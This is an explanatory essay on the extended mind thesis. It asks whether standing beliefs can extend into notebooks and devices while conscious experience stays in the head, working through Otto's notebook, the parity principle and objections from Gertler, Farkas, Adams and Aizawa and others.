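# Can beliefs extend into notebooks and devices while conscious states stay in the head?

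## The extended mind thesis and the kinds of mental state it covers

The split view is a position in the philosophy of mind. It holds that a belief can lie partly outside the body, in a notebook or phone that the person routinely consults, but that no conscious experience does. On this view, an address written in a notebook may be something a person believes even while the notebook is shut, but the pain of a stubbed toe depends on the brain alone.

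The idea that beliefs can extend into notebooks and devices comes from the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a subject's mental states or processes, not merely causes of them. Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the thesis its standard defence in *The Extended Mind*. According to a note under the title, their names are listed in order of how firmly each believed the thesis, with Clark first. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers still describes himself as sympathetic to the thesis, with some doubts about whether it is true.

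### Otto, Inga and the notebook

Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decides to see it. She thinks, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she stopped to think, just as everyone believes thousands of things that are not on their mind. Philosophers call a belief that a person has without currently thinking of it a standing, or dispositional, belief.

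Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere and looks things up when he needs them. When he hears about the same exhibition as Inga, he reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. The entry does for him what memory does for Inga, because it is there when he needs it, it guides what he does, and he trusts it without question. In their view, a piece of information is a belief because of the role it plays, and a written entry can play that role as well as neurons can.

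Clark and Chalmers argue from how we explain actions. Inga walked to 53rd Street because she wanted to see the exhibition and believed that the museum was there. The same explanation works for Otto. Someone who denies that he had this belief has to say instead that he wanted to see the exhibition, that he believed the address was in his notebook, and that the notebook said 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers think the extra step is unnecessary. Otto uses the notebook in nearly everything he does, so it would appear in every explanation of his behaviour, just as Inga's memory could appear in every explanation of hers, though we normally leave it out.

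Clark and Chalmers admit that this may stretch the ordinary use of the word "belief", but they argue that we should use it to cover Otto because a notion that groups him with Inga explains more. Critics therefore cannot refute them by appealing to ordinary usage, and have to find a difference between Otto and Inga that matters to explanation. They have proposed several.

The comparison rests on the parity principle. Suppose that, while a person works on a task, part of the world does a job that we would not hesitate to call cognitive if it went on in the head. Under the principle, that part of the world is part of the person's cognitive process. Clark calls the principle a rule of thumb in *Memento's Revenge*. It is used to stop location inside or outside the skull from counting, by itself, for or against calling something thinking. As Akagi (2009) points out, a stone would not carry out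 cognitive processes just because it was in someone's head.

The principle is about processes, and Clark and Chalmers first apply it to the rotation of falling shapes in the video game Tetris. A belief is a state, which someone can be in for years, asleep or awake. Clark and Chalmers say that their argument about processes is compatible with every belief, desire and experience depending on the brain alone, and they introduce Otto to argue that beliefs can extend too. For this reason, Akagi distinguishes a hypothesis about extended cognition from one about extended mentality. Brie Gertler, a critic, calls the claim about particular beliefs the more contentious of the two. Someone can think that long multiplication on paper takes place partly on the paper and still think that Otto has no belief about the museum's address until he reads it.

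Not every handy source of information qualifies as a store of beliefs. Clark and Chalmers look at what makes Otto's case a clear one and find four features:

- The notebook is constantly there. Where its contents bear on what he is doing, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- When he finds an entry, he endorses it automatically.
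- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Suppose a prankster writes a false address in Otto's notebook, where Otto will find it easily and trust it at once. Otto already believes the false address before he reads it, unless belief requires past endorsement.

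In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark applies the other three conditions to several candidates. An implant that rotates shapes for a Tetris player meets them, but a book in his home library does not. Google on a phone also fails, because people do not automatically endorse what they find there, and other people rarely meet the conditions. Some of these verdicts could change because they depend on habit and equipment. A colleague of Chalmers likes to say that the thesis was false in 1995 and that smartphones have since made it true.

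Akagi objects that the conditions are ad hoc, and Clark and Chalmers did draw them from Otto's case, which they were defending. The list therefore cannot be evidence that Otto has the belief. It is a way to judge how closely another case resembles his. Clark and Chalmers expect the word "belief" to fit less well as the resemblance fades, with no sharp line.

### What it takes for a state to extend

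The claim that a mental state extends is about the location of its vehicle, the physical thing that carries it, rather than its content, which is what the state is about. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, gives the example of a thought that the beach is distant. The beach may be miles away, but on most accounts the thought's vehicle is brain activity, entirely in the head. Otto's and Inga's beliefs have the same content, the address of a museum, but Inga's vehicle is some trace in her brain, while Otto's, if Clark and Chalmers are right, includes ink on paper.

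This distinction also means that we can't infer where the machinery behind an experience is from where the experience seems to be. A toothache feels as if it is in the tooth, and someone who watches a bird fly past sees motion out in the world. Clark notes that key parts of the machinery for seeing motion appear to be in a small region of the brain known as MT. People with damage there perceive the world as a series of still moments.

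Causing a mental state is also different from constituting it, which means being part of it. In one of Clark's examples, a woman turns her head, sees a pink elephant, and comes to believe that there is an elephant in the room. The movement caused her belief but need not be part of it, since the changed activity in her brain may by itself be enough for her to have the belief. In his other example, the incoming signal controls the picture on a television set from moment to moment, but the transmitter is not part of the equipment whose activity is sufficient for the picture.

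Clark argues that Otto's notebook is more than a transmitter because the notebook and Otto's brain together control his behaviour in the way distinctive of a standing belief. The notebook's strong and frequent effects on Otto can't explain the difference, since the transmitter affects the television in the same way. Clark's answer is only as good as the account of belief behind it. Those who think a belief is whatever plays the right role can accept that the notebook is part of one, while those who think a belief needs a special kind of inner vehicle will class the notebook with the transmitter.

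An older doctrine is also called externalism. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people drink and bathe in is a substance called XYZ instead of H2O. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both think "water is wet", but they are thinking about different substances. Burge made a similar point about a person's linguistic community, using the word "arthritis" as his example. Both arguments concern what fixes a thought's content, and they are compatible with the thought's vehicle, the physical state that carries the content, always being inside the skull.

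Clark and Chalmers call Putnam's externalism passive and their own active. In Putnam's case, the relevant outside factors are in the distant causal history of a belief. If the woman from Earth found herself on Twin Earth this afternoon, her beliefs would still concern ordinary water, and she and her double behave exactly alike. Otto's notebook affects what he does now. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who matches Otto from the skin inward but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake as the museum's address. Both men set out for the museum, but they walk to different streets. Clark treats the two externalisms as independent of each other. The claim that an experience's content depends on the environment leaves open where its vehicle is.

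Chalmers has since narrowed the thesis, because its original form covered a case that hardly anyone disputes. In one example, a woman called Diva loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through a silicon circuit outside her head, connected directly to her brain by wires or radio. Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, whom Chalmers ranks as perhaps the most sustained opponents of the thesis, agree that thinking can extend into such a circuit. Otto's case is harder because he has to look at his notebook and write in it. Chalmers therefore takes the distinctive claim to be that minds can extend through perception and action. The split view, likewise, denies only that experience extends into things a person has to perceive and handle. If engineers moved the brain circuits that support an experience into hardware like Diva's, the experience would extend as easily as her division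 does.

### Standing, occurrent and conscious states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this standing belief even though the thought rarely crosses his mind, much as a woman who runs a six-minute mile is still a six-minute miler when she is asleep. The belief is occurrent when he sees a plaid tie and thinks how hideous it is.

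Writers on belief often use "occurrent" only for what is at the front of the mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who watches a sparrow take a dust bath and thinks that birds are cute. In a wider sense, an occurrent state is any mental state or process that is active at the time, conscious or not. If a man gives up trying to remember an actor's name and it comes to him ten minutes later, some search went on in between without his being aware of it. Clark and Chalmers mention memory retrieval, language and skill learning as cognition that goes on largely outside consciousness.

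"Conscious" also has more than one sense. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) separates two notions that he thinks people constantly confuse. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Examples include being in pain and hearing a sound as coming from the left, which differs from hearing it as coming from the right. Block says he cannot define this notion without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. If a woman sees that it is raining, takes an umbrella, and tells her husband to take one, her perception of the rain is access-conscious. Block does not make speech a requirement, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

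Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness usually go together. Block gives an everyday example in which they don't. A woman is deep in conversation, and at noon she realises that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's account, she was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but access-conscious of it only from noon. A sceptic can reply that she didn't experience the noise until she noticed it, and the example alone doesn't rule this out. Block knows of no actual case of access without experience, so he imagines a patient who is blind in part of his visual field but simply finds himself knowing what is there, without any experience of seeing it.

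The difficult word in the definition is "poised". Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* takes Block to mean a kind of disposition, and Otto is also disposed to reason and act on what is in his notebook while it is shut. On Block's picture, the entry is still not access-conscious at that point. A content becomes access-conscious when a representation of it reaches the system in charge of reasoning and action, and the entry doesn't reach that system until Otto opens the notebook. For a standing belief, it is enough that the information can get there when he needs it. Chalmers rests his own version of the split view on the question of how direct the availability must be for consciousness.

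### Four combinations

Clark and Chalmers never claimed that conscious experience extends beyond the head. They suspect that some people resist extended cognition because they equate the cognitive with the conscious, and they reply that much cognition is not conscious. They concede that consciousness outside the head is "far from plausible" in their cases and, in discussing belief, allow that experiences "may be determined internally". They argue for neither claim. Clark made the restriction explicit in 2009, writing that the original thesis was "concerned only with the vehicles of non-conscious mental states", such as standing beliefs.

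He had reason to spell this out, because Alva Noë and Evan Thompson had written that externalism about vehicles entails that neural systems are not sufficient for consciousness, and they had named Clark and Chalmers among the advocates of this externalism. The case of Otto does not support that conclusion about consciousness, because it depends on whether information is ready for use over the long run. But the case is also no evidence that consciousness stays in the head. That claim needs separate support, and a philosopher can hold any of the four combinations of views on whether beliefs extend and whether conscious states do.

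Both belief and consciousness may extend. Clark lists Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley among believers in the extended mind, but they are also among his main opponents on consciousness. Their arguments about experience start from perception and the loops between brain, body and surroundings when an animal looks around or moves, so they do not depend on the Otto example.

The split view is that beliefs may extend into notebooks and devices while conscious states stay in the head. Clark and Chalmers both hold versions of this view, which differ in strength. Clark concludes that the machinery of experience is "probably" all in the brain and central nervous system, and he regards this as a contingent fact about human beings. Chalmers gives a reason why experience could not extend through perception and action at all, though he does not consider it conclusive.

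Another possible view is that consciousness extends but beliefs do not. Naive realists about perception, such as Martin, hold that some of the objects a person perceives are constituents of the experience, so a tree is part of the experience of seeing it. A naive realist who denied that Otto has a belief about the museum would hold that only consciousness extends. Clark leaves naive realism aside in his own argument, but he remarks that, if it succeeded, naive realism might blur the line between vehicle and content for perception.

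Another possibility is that neither beliefs nor conscious states extend. Adams and Aizawa, as Clark reports in *Memento's Revenge*, think that cognition could extend beyond the body, perhaps in some alien species, but that it does not in humans. Jesse Prinz denies that consciousness extends beyond the skull, because no one has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience in content and timing. A more radical argument that neither extends starts from an objection Chalmers attributes to Gertler, that notebook entries are not conscious and so are not truly mental. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers had already described as extreme the view that only occurrent beliefs are real, though they granted that it may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has his belief. On that view, Inga also believed nothing about 53rd Street until she stopped to think.

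## Whether a notebook entry can be a standing belief

The clearest layout of the argument for extended belief comes from a critic. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, finds three main premises in Clark and Chalmers's discussion of Otto:

- The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in causing and explaining his thoughts and behaviour as the standing beliefs in his brain do.
- The standing beliefs in his brain are mental states of his.
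- Whatever plays the same part as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states.

If these premises are true, the entries are mental states of Otto's. The notebook is then part of his mind, since anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most critics deny that the entries play the same role as memories. Gertler grants that they do, but denies that standing beliefs are, strictly speaking, mental.

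### Belief as a role

According to functionalism, anything that plays the role of a mental state is one, whatever it is made of. A belief's role consists of what usually causes it, how it combines with other beliefs and desires, and what behaviour it leads to. Wadham explains in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* that Clark relies on a version by Frank Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell, in which our everyday understanding of one another settles what that role is. If Jones crouches in a river sieving mud, we say that he believes there is gold in the river and wants to find it. We can say so without any theory about what, in his head or elsewhere, carries the belief. A rival version, empirical functionalism, leaves it to psychology to discover the role. This makes it harder to count Otto's notebook entries as beliefs, because psychologists describe human memory in detail that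 no notebook matches.

Farkas, in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*, doubts that any theory of standing states can do without roles altogether. A belief doesn't feel like anything when its holder isn't thinking about it, and its content alone doesn't make it a belief, since one person can desire what another believes. But someone can hold that a conscious state like pain counts as pain because of how it feels, whatever it causes. So a philosopher can consistently hold the split view by accepting the role principle for beliefs and rejecting it for experiences.

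### Whether the entry does what a memory does

Robert Rupert objects, in Chalmers's summary, that external "cognition" has a different psychological profile from ordinary human cognition and so isn't genuine cognition. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa give examples such as the recency effect. People who hear a list tend to remember the last items best, but Otto's notebook shows no such effect.

In reply, Wadham reports, Clark imagines a Martian whose memory shows no recency effect but who is otherwise psychologically just like us. We would say that the Martian remembers things, so the recency effect can't be essential to memory. Chalmers likewise thinks the objection leads to an implausible chauvinism about humans. Rupert, who prefers empirical functionalism, could say that the Martian has something that resembles memory but isn't memory. He would then have to say the same of any intelligent creature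 whose recall differed from ours in the details psychologists happen to measure.

Inga and Otto also differ in how they update their information, which matters more in everyday life. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, she drops the old address, and some of her other beliefs change too. Otto has to cross out the old address himself and then, as Farkas points out, search the notebook for anything else the move affects, such as the address of the museum café or the distance from his apartment. But he could use an electronic organiser that updates related entries. Ordinary believers also fail to keep their beliefs consistent. Someone can believe that she has a dentist's appointment on Wednesday afternoon and that she will be at a lecture then, and not notice the clash.

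Another difference is that Otto has to do something to get the information. Farkas replies, on behalf of the view that notebook entries can be beliefs, that people often have to do something to remember, too. For example, they work out the date of their first visit to a museum from other visits, or recite four lines of a poem to reach the fifth.

The philosopher Terry Dartnall argued that the notebook is the wrong sort of thing to be a memory because it is static. Human memory reconstructs what it stores, and later events and present moods change what a person recalls. Clark accepts the difference but says that the information's role once Otto retrieves it is what counts. He adds that for many years the standard picture of human memory was stored text and rules, and that nobody thought humans would not be thinkers if this were true.

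Kim Sterelny objects that the notebook is in a public place, where other people can get at it. Animals that rely on perception have learned to be careful because other creatures try to fool them, while signals inside the body need no such vetting. Clark replies that we don't vet everything we perceive. Viewers of short film clips routinely miss large changes to the scene while they attend to something else, and he takes this to mean that the brain relies on the visible world to stay the same, as it would rely on its own memory. Clark says the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if Otto found out that someone was altering his entries and began to double-check them. He also concedes that information kept in a public place probably never works in exactly the way biological memory does, but he thinks it would be too strict to require an exact match, because recall differs between people,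 and in one person from hour to hour.

Wadham thinks all these replies go wrong by taking the differences one at a time. Suppose someone insists that a drumstick is a pen. He points out that a pen that has run out of ink can't write either, and that some pens don't look like pens. He could answer every objection this way and the drumstick still wouldn't be a pen, because although a pen can lack any one of the usual features, a drumstick lacks too many of them. Otto's entries may likewise differ from memories in too many ways at once, and the example of a Martian who differs from us in only one way doesn't rule this out.

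Wadham argues that Clark hasn't shown that Otto has the belief, not that Otto lacks it, and he seems right about the Martians. That leaves Clark and Chalmers's original reason, that the entry explains Otto's trip as Inga's memory explains hers. If we use the notion of belief to explain what people do, the differences that matter are those that would make such explanations fail. Very few fail because the notebook lacks a recency effect, but many would if Otto often forgot to update it.

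### Derived content and coupling

Adams and Aizawa have two more objections. The first is that cognition requires content that doesn't depend on convention. They hold that brain states have such content, whereas the content of Otto's notebook is derived, because its words mean what they do only through how English speakers use them.

Clark doubts the distinction but argues that he doesn't need to reject it. Someone who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is thinking, even though the overlap stands for the sets' shared members only by convention. He also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed pages in their heads to read later. We would count the stored pages as part of Martian memory, even though the words on them get their meaning from convention. Clark says that Adams and Aizawa themselves admit it is unclear to what extent every state in a cognitive process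 must have content of its own. Farkas (2019), in *Extended mental features*, sets the issue aside because the question is whether Otto, who undoubtedly has a mind, has a certain belief, not whether the ink has one.

Chalmers replies that the content of biological memories is also derived, from their relations to conscious states. If so, having derived content doesn't distinguish Otto's notebook entries from Inga's memories. But this reply also makes the contents of standing beliefs depend on consciousness, which is close to Gertler's view.

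The other objection is that the argument mistakes coupling for constitution. Otto's close interaction with his notebook doesn't establish that the notebook is part of his mind. Fred Adams and Aizawa note that nerve cells act directly on the muscles they control without being part of them. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, agree that such an inference would be a fallacy but deny that anyone makes it. On their reading, the close interaction helps to show that the notebook does the same job as a memory, and the notebook counts as part of a larger system that includes Otto because it does that job. They compare writing down "2 + 2 = 4", where the pencil only records an answer already worked out in the head, with multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper, where the position of the digits on the page is part of how one gets the answer. Their example of a bungee jumper illustrates why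 close interaction is not enough by itself. The jumper and the cord affect each other's movements, but no part of his thinking takes place in the cord.

This disposes of the charge of fallacy, but it makes everything depend on whether the entry really does a memory's job.

### Believing the internet

If information that is always at hand and automatically trusted can be a belief, people with phones may believe an enormous amount that they have never read. Farkas describes Lotte, who carries an electronic reader with a searchable 37-volume history of Europe from a source she trusts completely. Whenever a question about English history comes up, she looks up the answer and accepts what she finds. The book is reliably available and easy to use, yet she doesn't seem to be an expert on English history. Someone who had merely memorised the dates would have learned something, but Lotte doesn't seem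 to have.

Lotte then enrols in a philosophy programme and passes her exams with the help of a consultant, whom she can reach by radio at any hour. She understands what he tells her and always accepts it. When her professor objects that she had help, she replies that nobody helped her, because the consultant's knowledge is part of her own mind and so she knew the answers.

Chalmers can restrict what counts as a belief by requiring that a person automatically endorse the information on finding it, and also that they consciously endorsed it in the past. He is willing to accept any remaining cases as a surprising truth. The past-endorsement condition is nearly the only thing that keeps Lotte from believing most of the sentences in her history of Europe, since she has never considered them. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about this condition, and someone who drops it has few other grounds for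 denying that she believes those sentences.

Mark Sprevak tries to remove the other conditions too, using his own Martian examples. As Wadham reports them, one Martian's memories are neither reliably available nor typically used, another runs a needless plausibility check on whatever it recalls, and a third finds its memories hard to reach. All of them still seem to have beliefs, so none of the conditions is strictly necessary. Sprevak concludes that Clark's method of argument would count almost anything a person can read as one of their beliefs, and he blames functionalism for this. Clark could reply that the conditions matter together, even if none is required individually. But then, as Wadham observes, his critics can say the same about the differences between Otto and Inga. If Clark tests his opponents' conditions one by one, he has to test his own the same way.

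Sprevak's result is less damaging if belief shades off gradually, as Clark and Chalmers expected. Otto, who wrote his entries himself and has relied on them for years, can differ greatly from Lotte, who downloaded a file, even if nobody can say exactly where belief stops. But this leaves many cases in between undecided, and Farkas's real worry is about those. She thinks we may have no principled way to say which standing states belong to a person.

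### A parity principle for internalists

Clark presents the parity principle as a way to remove a bias in favour of the head. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* offers an opposing principle, that a process in the head isn't cognitive if we would unhesitatingly refuse to call it cognitive outside the head. We don't ordinarily regard a written store of information as mental, so by this principle a store in the brain that does the same job isn't mental either, and Inga's standing belief about the museum is ruled out along with Otto's. Conscious experience still counts as mental, because we can at least make sense of experience going on outside the body, as people do when they wonder whether out-of-body experiences are real.

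Clark warns against thinking that something can't be mental because it is outside the skull, and the internalist can claim that it is just as fair to warn against thinking that something must be mental because it is inside. Both rules lead to conclusions most people would find odd, since common sense holds that standing beliefs are mental and that notebooks aren't. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* concludes that nobody can choose between the rules without already having decided whether minds can extend, and that Clark and Chalmers therefore beg the question.

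The charge succeeds against anyone who uses the parity principle as a proof. Both rules require us to treat the notebook and the memory alike. Neither settles whether both count as mental or neither does, though other considerations might. Clark counts both because leaving out everything a person knows but isn't thinking of would, he says, "shrink the mind and self beyond recognition". To judge that reason, we need to look at the view of someone who accepts this smaller mind.

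### Gertler's narrow mind

Gertler agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook is as much a part of his mind as his standing beliefs are, but she thinks neither is part of it. On her view, only occurrent states, such as sensations and the beliefs and desires active in someone's current thinking, are mental without qualification. Standing states are mental in a derivative sense, because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thought. She is interested in the mind that philosophers discuss when they ask what a self is: the thing that explains a person's behaviour, distinguishes them from other people, and is open to them in a way it isn't to anyone else. She argues that neither the notebook nor standing beliefs meet any of these conditions.

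The first objection concerns explanation. Otto walks to 53rd Street only because he reads the notebook and comes to think that the museum is there. Twin Otto, whose notebook has the wrong address, goes to 51st Street because he comes to think something else. If Twin Otto misread his handwriting and took the 1 for a 3, he would go to 53rd Street too. Once we fix what each man is thinking at the time, the notebook's contents make no further difference to where he goes. Clark and Chalmers made the same complaint about the external facts in Putnam's Twin Earth case. To avoid the objection, they would have to say that a standing state can produce behaviour without any occurrent thought in between. But then Otto could load his information into a robot, and whatever the robot did as a result would seem to be Otto's own behaviour.

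This argument would also imply that Otto's occurrent thoughts don't explain his walk. If we hold fixed the signals that reach his leg muscles, he walks to 53rd Street whatever he is thinking, but we don't conclude that his thoughts fail to explain why he goes. An earlier cause can explain an outcome even if it works only through a later one. Standing beliefs also explain things that no single thought does, such as why Inga would have gone to 53rd Street on any day that year if she had wanted to see the museum.

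Another objection is that Clark and Chalmers's four conditions include too much in a mind. In Gertler's example, a demon controls Elsa's thoughts and gives her whatever occurrent beliefs he chooses. He is always there, she never has to decode his messages, and she can't help accepting them. She also once agreed to the arrangement because she thought he was virtuous. Gertler argues that the demon therefore meets all four conditions and would be part of Elsa's mind. But when Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether a demon controls her, she is surely wondering about something outside her mind.

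The demon may not meet the conditions, which apply to information already stored for someone to consult, like the museum's address in the notebook. A demon who makes up Elsa's beliefs on a whim stores nothing for her, so we can't say she already held them. A demon who kept a fixed list would be a harder case, and Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to accept that this demon was part of Elsa's mind.

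Her last objection is about privacy. Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. They share one notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it also holds Ingo's, and the very same belief is in two minds. Otto then has no special access to what he believes, because his brother can look it up just as well. Ingo must also check that Otto relies on the notebook, but Otto can't tell what he believes simply by reading either, because he has to assume that he has the right notebook. If someone swapped it for an hour with a near-copy that gives the wrong address, and Otto consulted the copy to find out what he believes, he would get the wrong answer.

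In reply to a similar point by Martin Davies, Clark suggests that it may be only a fact about present human biology that I alone can consult my memories. If scientists enabled someone else to consult them occasionally, the memories would still be mine. This seems a fair answer about *standing* beliefs. Privileged access is much harder to give up for occurrent thoughts, and Gertler thinks this contrast supports her view.

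Clark and Chalmers raised a problem for her view in 1998. If a self is only a bundle of occurrent states, it is hard to see what makes today's thoughts and last year's thoughts the thoughts of one person. We would usually cite the memories, convictions and long-term plans that last from one year to the next, but she has put those outside the mind. She answers with an analogy to a car factory. The cars it makes belong together because they come from the same factory, though the factory isn't a car. In the same way, a person's occurrent states could belong together because the same organism produced them, even if whatever produced them isn't mental. She calls this only a sketch. It may explain why the states go together, but on her view a person in dreamless sleep still has nothing that is mental in the full sense.

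Farkas doubts that excluding such knowledge from the mind would settle much. Lotte could agree that her knowledge of philosophy isn't part of her mind and still insist that it is *hers*, which was the claim that bothered her professor. Whatever we decide to call mental, we would still have to say which beliefs are a person's own.

If Gertler is right, everything strictly mental is occurrent, so no mental state extends into a notebook, and belief and consciousness need no different treatment. A defender of the split view therefore has to show that standing beliefs belong to the mind. The best reason to think they do is that we can hardly explain what people do over weeks and years without them. Gertler and her opponents agree that *if* Inga's standing belief is part of her mind, Otto's entry is part of his. This is the best-supported claim in the debate, and Gertler accepts it even though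 she rejects the extended mind.

### Diva and the two versions of the thesis

Farkas objects instead that the extended mind thesis, as its defenders usually state it, is hardly worth disputing. She starts from Clark's reply to a hostile review by the philosopher Jerry Fodor in the *London Review of Books*. Clark described how researchers at the University of California damaged a neuron in a spiny lobster and replaced it with a silicon circuit, which restored the animal's rhythmic chewing. He then imagined Diva, who has lost the ability to divide and regains it through an external circuit. He wrote that accepting her case is enough to establish the key principle of his book *Supersizing the Mind*.

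If so, Farkas replies, it is hard to see why anyone objected to the principle. Diva's extended circuit does what a piece of her brain used to do, and the rest of her brain deals with it as it dealt with that piece. Even Descartes could accept this. He thought that the body was a machine and that the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, directly caused many of our mental states, so he would have had no reason to object to a replacement gland of a different shape. Diva's thoughts are also no less private, and no less able to guide what she does, because a part sticks out of her head.

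Diva can divide "just as before", but Otto can't use the museum's address just as Inga does, because he has to read it and update it by hand. Farkas therefore separates two theses. One is that the *physical basis* of a mental state can lie partly outside the body, as in Diva's case. The other is that the *role* of a standing state is broad enough to include states that, like Otto's, show up in consciousness and behaviour in a somewhat unusual way.

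The thesis about roles has nothing to do with location. Sprevak's Martians could have a notebook-like mechanism inside their heads, and we would face the same question about whether its entries were beliefs. A forgetful Otto could also consult an immaterial spirit, which has no location. Those who deny that he believes what is in his notebook would also deny that he believes what the spirit will tell him.

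The two theses also differ in what they imply about consciousness. Farkas imagines Hera, who loses her hearing through brain damage and regains it with an external silicon circuit. If Diva's division extends, so does Hera's experience of sound, and Clark has no good reason to deny that experience can extend. The thesis about roles doesn't imply this. We can argue about which features of a standing belief's usual role matter and which we can overlook. Farkas says there is no comparable argument about an experience, because the device either produces it or doesn't. This supports the split view, but some of its supporters may not want this version, because it treats Otto's case as a loosening of our standard for calling something a belief.

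Chalmers accepts the complaint. He says that counting Adams, Aizawa and Rupert as supporters because they accept Diva's case would be like the United States declaring victory in Vietnam and going home. But he rejects Farkas's thesis about roles as the remedy, because it leaves out extension altogether and covers only standing states, whereas he wants to include the rotation of shapes in Tetris. He also doesn't want the core thesis to be that minds *actually* extend today, since that would become false if people stopped using notebooks. A thesis that excludes science-fiction cases would depend on the date, because some of today's science fiction will be ordinary technology in a hundred years.

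His own remedy is to require that minds extend through perception and action. On the revised thesis, external things can be parts of a person's mental states and processes *in virtue of* the person's interacting with them in those ways. This covers Otto and the Tetris player, who sees the tiles and presses a button, but not Diva. Clark makes a similar point in his letter to the *London Review*, where he wrote that if we altered Diva's device so that it reached her brain through her senses, we would get what he and Chalmers had called an extended mind.

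### Perception and action as the edge of the mind

The revised thesis makes it easy to state the objection that Chalmers thinks is by far the strongest, which is that the mind may be only what goes on between perception and action. Otto perceives his notebook when he looks at it and acts on it when he writes in it, so the notebook would fall outside his mind. Chalmers remembers the philosopher Philip Pettit putting a version of this objection to him in Florence in August 1995, after his first talk on the extended mind.

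Chalmers thinks the objection explains much of the resistance to the Otto case. Diva's circuit and Otto's notebook are both outside the skull, but only the notebook strikes people as the wrong sort of thing to be part of a mind. If people resisted the notebook because it is outside the skull, they should resist the circuit too.

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto does not perceive his notebook in the relevant sense. If Otto and the notebook are treated as one system, they wrote, information merely flows from one part to another, much as it does within a brain. Clark still defended this claim in *Memento's Revenge*, though he conceded that each side risked begging the question. Chalmers now calls the claim "something of a stretch", since Otto plainly sees the notebook. He suggests that anyone who disagrees can speak of "sensorimotor interaction" instead, because nobody denies that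 Otto uses his eyes and hands.

Clark and Chalmers also give the example of the robot in the *Terminator* films, whose memories appear as text in its field of view. The example shows that remembering can involve something like reading. But the text comes from inside the robot rather than through its eyes, so someone who thinks that getting information through perception doesn't count as remembering can still agree that the robot remembers.

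Chalmers replies by rejecting the boundary at perception and action, and he accepts that this revises our ordinary idea of the mind. He argues that beliefs matter because of what they explain, and that they can explain it from either side of the boundary. Otto's notebook entry explains his walk to 53rd Street much as Inga's memory explains hers, though Otto has to read the entry. Chalmers doesn't consider the objection decisive, and he later uses the same boundary to argue that consciousness stays inside the head. His reply has force only if standing beliefs explain what people do, which Gertler disputes. Someone who thinks they do has a reason to disregard the boundary, but if only Otto's present thoughts explain his walk, the entry is just something he saw.

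## States that are active without being conscious

If Otto's notebook entry is a belief, it is both standing and non-conscious, so the example fits two versions of the split view, on which the entry extends but Otto's experiences don't. Someone who holds this view may think that only standing states can extend, since a standing state only has to be ready for use, or that any non-conscious state can, including one that is active at the time. Farkas's thesis about roles covers only standing states. Clark describes the original thesis as one about non-conscious states, which is a wider class, though his example is again a standing belief.

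The two versions have the same implications for a shut notebook and a toothache, but different implications for states that are occurrent but not conscious. We therefore need to know whether such states exist and whether any of them extend beyond the head.

### Tetris, gesture and driving

In Tetris, the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers compare three ways to find out whether a shape fits. The player can turn it in her imagination, press a button that turns it on the screen, or, in some future, use a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer does. They think we would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and that by the parity principle we should count the computer's work too. They cite figures from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that a quarter turn takes about 100 milliseconds on the screen, plus about 200 to choose the button,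 while the same turn takes about a second in the imagination. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, not only to place it.

The rotation on the screen is occurrent, and Clark and Chalmers count it as extended cognition. It is less clear whether it is conscious. The player has an experience of seeing the shape turn, but a defender of the split view can say that this experience depends on her brain and that only the turning is on the screen. But someone who turns a shape in her head usually pictures it turning, which is also an experience. If the button replaces the picturing, then by parity, part of the experience seems to be on the screen. Clark and Chalmers can answer that the button replaces only the work of finding out whether the shape fits. This seems reasonable, since a player who got the answer without picturing anything would play just as well.

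Gesture is another active, or occurrent, process. People move their hands while they reason, and Clark cites research by Susan Goldin-Meadow and David McNeill to support the idea that these movements help build a train of thought as well as express it. A speaker may feel her hands move without noticing what the movement contributes to her reasoning, so that contribution can be non-conscious. Hands are outside the brain but inside the body, so whether the process counts as extended depends on where we draw the boundary. If Clark is right, some thinking takes place outside the head, but this doesn't show that any takes place in notebooks.

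Vold (2015) points out in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* that an expert driver controls the car with fast, unconscious motor skills. The driver is conscious of the road, but not of every small correction to the wheel. These processes are occurrent and non-conscious, and Vold doesn't claim that they extend. She uses them to challenge the idea that only conscious states need very fast processing in the brain. A supporter of the wider version of the split view can say that these processes stay in the driver's nervous system, because that version allows non-conscious states to extend but doesn't require them to.

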